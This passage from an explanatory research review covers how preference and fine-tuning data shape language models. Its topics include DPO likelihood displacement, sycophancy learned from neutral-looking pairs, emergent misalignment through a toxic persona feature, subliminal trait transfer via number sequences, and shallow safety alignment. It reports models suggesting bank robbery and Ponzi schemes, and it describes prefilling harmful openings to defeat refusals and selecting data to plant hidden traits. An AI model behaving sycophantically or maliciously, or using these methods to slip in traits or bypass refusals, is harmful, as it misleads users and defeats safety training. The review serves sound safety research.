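The cause lies in how the model represents words. A token's raw score is the dot product of the model's current hidden state and the token's vector. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so the subtraction removes much of what they share, including the negative meaning. In a made-up example, the first number in each vector measures how affirmative a word is, and the second measures how common it is as a short answer. If the chosen token "No" is (−2, 1) and the rejected token "Never" is (−3, 0), the hidden state moves by (−2, 1) − (−3, 0) = (1,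 1).

| Token | Vector | Change in raw score |
|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | −1 |
| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 |

"No" gains 2 relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains the most. Training also changes the vectors themselves, which the example leaves out.

The same thing happened when the researchers used DPO to make models refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they paired two of the model's own answers and preferred refusals to other answers. Both answers were refusals for more than 70 percent of the requests, so DPO was mostly favouring one refusal over another. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates also dropped when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals. No response in those pairs complied with a request, so the weights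 could not have indicated that the models would comply more often.

A score based on the model's hidden states identified the pairs responsible for the drop in refusals. The score is high when the two responses in a pair have similar hidden states, and training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, so comparing the words would not have been enough to find these pairs.

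Displacement is often harmless, because the probability can move to other good answers. But it doesn't seem to reverse on its own. In a summarization experiment in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.99 percent of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass over the data lost more in the second. With a modified loss, the figure was 10.91 percent.

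### Habits and tastes from unrelated pairs

Likelihood displacement produces unexpected answers to training prompts, whereas the sycophancy in OLMo 3 appeared in a kind of conversation that the preference data hardly contain. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures how often the model switches from a correct factual answer to a wrong one after a user objects. The rate rose from 12 to 32 percent during the DPO stage. Only 11 conversations in the dataset of about 260,000 pairs included a factual correction by the user, and none of them showed the model giving in wrongly.

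The chosen responses weren't more agreeable in general either. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.93 percent of chosen responses and 6.41 percent of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6 percent of the time. A reader who studied the rewarded content might have predicted less sycophancy.

The pairs did cause the habit, however. Training on the large-versus-small pairs alone gave a rate of 35 percent, compared with 0.6 percent when the labels were swapped. Removing up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce the habit, which suggests that many pairs each contributed a little. Token weights don't record which model wrote a response, but the best predictor of the habit was how sycophantic the writer of the chosen responses was relative to the writer of the rejected ones. In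 these pairs, the larger model wrote the chosen responses and was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of writers, the logarithm of this ratio explained about three-quarters of the variation in sycophancy.

The same dataset seems to have changed what the model recommends. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found that most language models say Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In three series of open models, the DPO stage raised the probability of picking the commonly recommended brand over the commonly named one by 11 to 24 points. Among the OLMo 3 preference pairs that asked for advice about these products, Parikh found only three chosen answers and one rejected answer that named the recommended brand first. The shift also extended beyond brands. When asked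 to choose a sauce, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gave pesto a probability of 5 percent before post-training, 27 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 67 percent after DPO.

It is unclear where these preferences came from. Parikh suspects they came from the judge models used to pick the better answers, and found that DPO moved another model, Tulu 3, 8 points toward the brands that its judge, GPT-4o, recommends. It is also less clear when the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 acquired its preferences, because its sampled brand recommendations changed during reinforcement learning, not DPO. In either case, a heat map of the preference data would contain almost nothing about running shoes.

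### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They used supervised fine-tuning, which normally gives every token of the response the same weight, so a perfect record of the weights would have shown the same weight on every token of code.

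In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They also got the effect with reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score that was higher for wrong answers.

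To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, had become more active. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning had apparently made the model draw more on a kind of character it had already learned. This may be why the misalignment was easy to reverse. After the training on insecure code, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples suppressed it completely.

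Later work also traces the cause to before fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for text related to persona features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination, which the weights used in fine-tuning do not record. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions in a model's activations before fine-tuning.

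One recent experiment provides more support for token-level analysis. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) studied models fine-tuned on about 7,000 medical questions with wrong answers. They scored each token by how much fine-tuning had raised its log-probability, which is the implicit token reward without the factor β. They then trained new, smaller models on the same text, leaving the highest-scoring 40 percent of tokens out of the loss, and tested them on eight non-medical questions.

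| Tokens left out of the loss | Misaligned answers, Llama | Misaligned answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40 percent | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40 percent | 0.4% | 0.1% |

This is close to the removal test that methods for weighting preference pairs still lack. In the Llama model, the high-scoring tokens were rarely medical terms. Words such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe" were overrepresented, which suggests that unjustified confidence mattered more than the medical content. For Qwen, the rarity of these words largely explained their high scores.

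The comparison with random tokens is not entirely fair, as Masud and Parvez acknowledge. High-scoring tokens tend to be harder to predict, so leaving them out removes more of the loss than leaving out the same number of random ones. The masked Llama model also learned the wrong advice less well in general, though the difference was much smaller for medical terms than for the confident words. Each result comes from a single training run.

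If the result holds up, scores for single tokens can locate the part of the data that caused a broad change. But Masud and Parvez got the scores by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original, and the training weights were presumably all equal. The scores also don't show what the change is. Someone who saw "completely" and "safe" highlighted in medical advice might expect an overconfident model, but probably not one that gives malicious answers on other subjects.

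### Subliminal learning

A model can even pass a trait to another model through data that consist only of numbers. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then say "cat" more often than before.

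A record of the token weights would list digits and commas. Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, removed the effect by masking the tokens that the teacher and student predict differently. Token weights could therefore mark the digits that carry the trait, but a reader could not tell that those digits have anything to do with cats.

The effect also occurs with preference labels. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A judge model told to love a certain animal scored each list by how much that instruction raised the list's probability. They used the highest-scoring list as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. They then trained one model with DPO on these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The first model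 gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second did on 82 percent of test questions for cats and 96 percent for lions, but only 52 percent for pandas, where chance is 50 percent. When the judge instead compared two lists and named the one it preferred, as judge models usually do, the figures were 0, 12 and 34 percent, so the preference did not pass to the model in the expected direction.

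Scores alone can also transfer a preference in reinforcement learning. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a judge that favors one animal scores a student's lists of numbers or invented syllables, and the student learns only from its own lists and these scores. The student's preference moved detectably toward the judge's animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. The effects were small. In one of the 17, the odds of one animal's name against another's differed by about 7 percent between students whose judges favored different animals. Removing only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed eliminated the transfer. This kind of training gives every token in a response the same reward, so a heat map would be uniform within each list.

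Ordinary preference pairs can also have hidden effects of this kind. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) start with a dataset that contains no Spanish. They score each pair by how much an instruction to answer in Spanish increases a model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one, and keep the highest-scoring pairs. A model trained on these pairs answers in Spanish.

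Their explanation is that almost every pair pushes a model slightly toward or away from any given behaviour. Suppose each pair's push toward Spanish is either 0.001 or −0.001. Over 10,000 random pairs, the pushes mostly cancel and typically total about 0.1 in either direction. If someone selects 10,000 pairs with positive pushes, the total is 10. Each pair and its heat map would still look ordinary.

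A post-hoc tool can find some of these effects by using the whole dataset at once. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) leave the model unchanged and search for the written instruction that best lowers the training loss. Their method recovered instructions naming the right animal from the number sequences in 18 of 20 runs. They also applied it to real preference pairs selected to make models sycophantic or malicious. For almost every model they tested, at least one of three attempts produced an instruction describing the trait, while randomly chosen pairs almost always led to generic instructions. The recovered text can include invented details, such as a warning about carbohydrates in an instruction to flatter the user.

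### Safety training in the first few tokens

The best case for a token-by-token measure comes from research on refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At each position in the answer, they measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, which suggests that safety training had mainly changed how the models begin a response.

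Qi and colleagues then tested this interpretation by changing how the responses began. When they made the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. With this opening, models without safety training behaved almost as safely as the chat models. When they instead started the chat models' responses with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the harmful share rose from near zero to more than 50 percent.

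The measure by position thus reflected a real change in the models and helped predict how they would behave under attack, and it has remained useful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a version of DPO that lowers the probability of unsafe text much further into the response. Between positions 20 and 100, the reduction averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO, and models trained this way were better at resisting attacks that supply the opening words.

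The KL divergence compares two finished models and is not a token weight. If the safety training weighted all positions equally, as plain DPO does, a heat map of the weights would have been uniform along the response. The concentration of the divergence in the first tokens came from what the models learned. Once a model has written "I cannot", a refusal usually follows anyway, so the later predictions needed little change.

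Even this measure misses some of what a model can do. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a harmful response. The model's activations at the marker clearly indicate that the text is harmful, far more than its activations at the preceding words do. A model can therefore have information about harm late in a response even when its predictions there have barely changed.

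### One record, different outcomes

If two training runs have the same record of token weights but produce different models, the record can't fully explain what changed. For example, Masud and Parvez recount that Betley and colleagues trained one model on insecure code and another on the same code in a harmless educational setting, which largely prevented the broader misalignment. The loss applied to the same tokens in both runs, but the prompts, which have no weights, were different.

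What a model learns also depends on the starting model. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the pieces of bad advice that cause the most misalignment differ between models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activations before fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

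Hu and colleagues found a similar gap in subliminal learning. Two Llama 3 models barely changed when trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for one animal, although the search for an instruction could identify the animal from the same numbers. Adding 16 random tokens to the system prompt (the standing instruction given before a conversation) during both training and testing made the preference appear.

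Even a full account of what changed in a model might not be enough to predict its behaviour in new cases. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The fine-tuned model named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent with no system prompt. The token weights and parameter changes were the same in both tests, so no one could have predicted the difference from them without also knowing the prompt.
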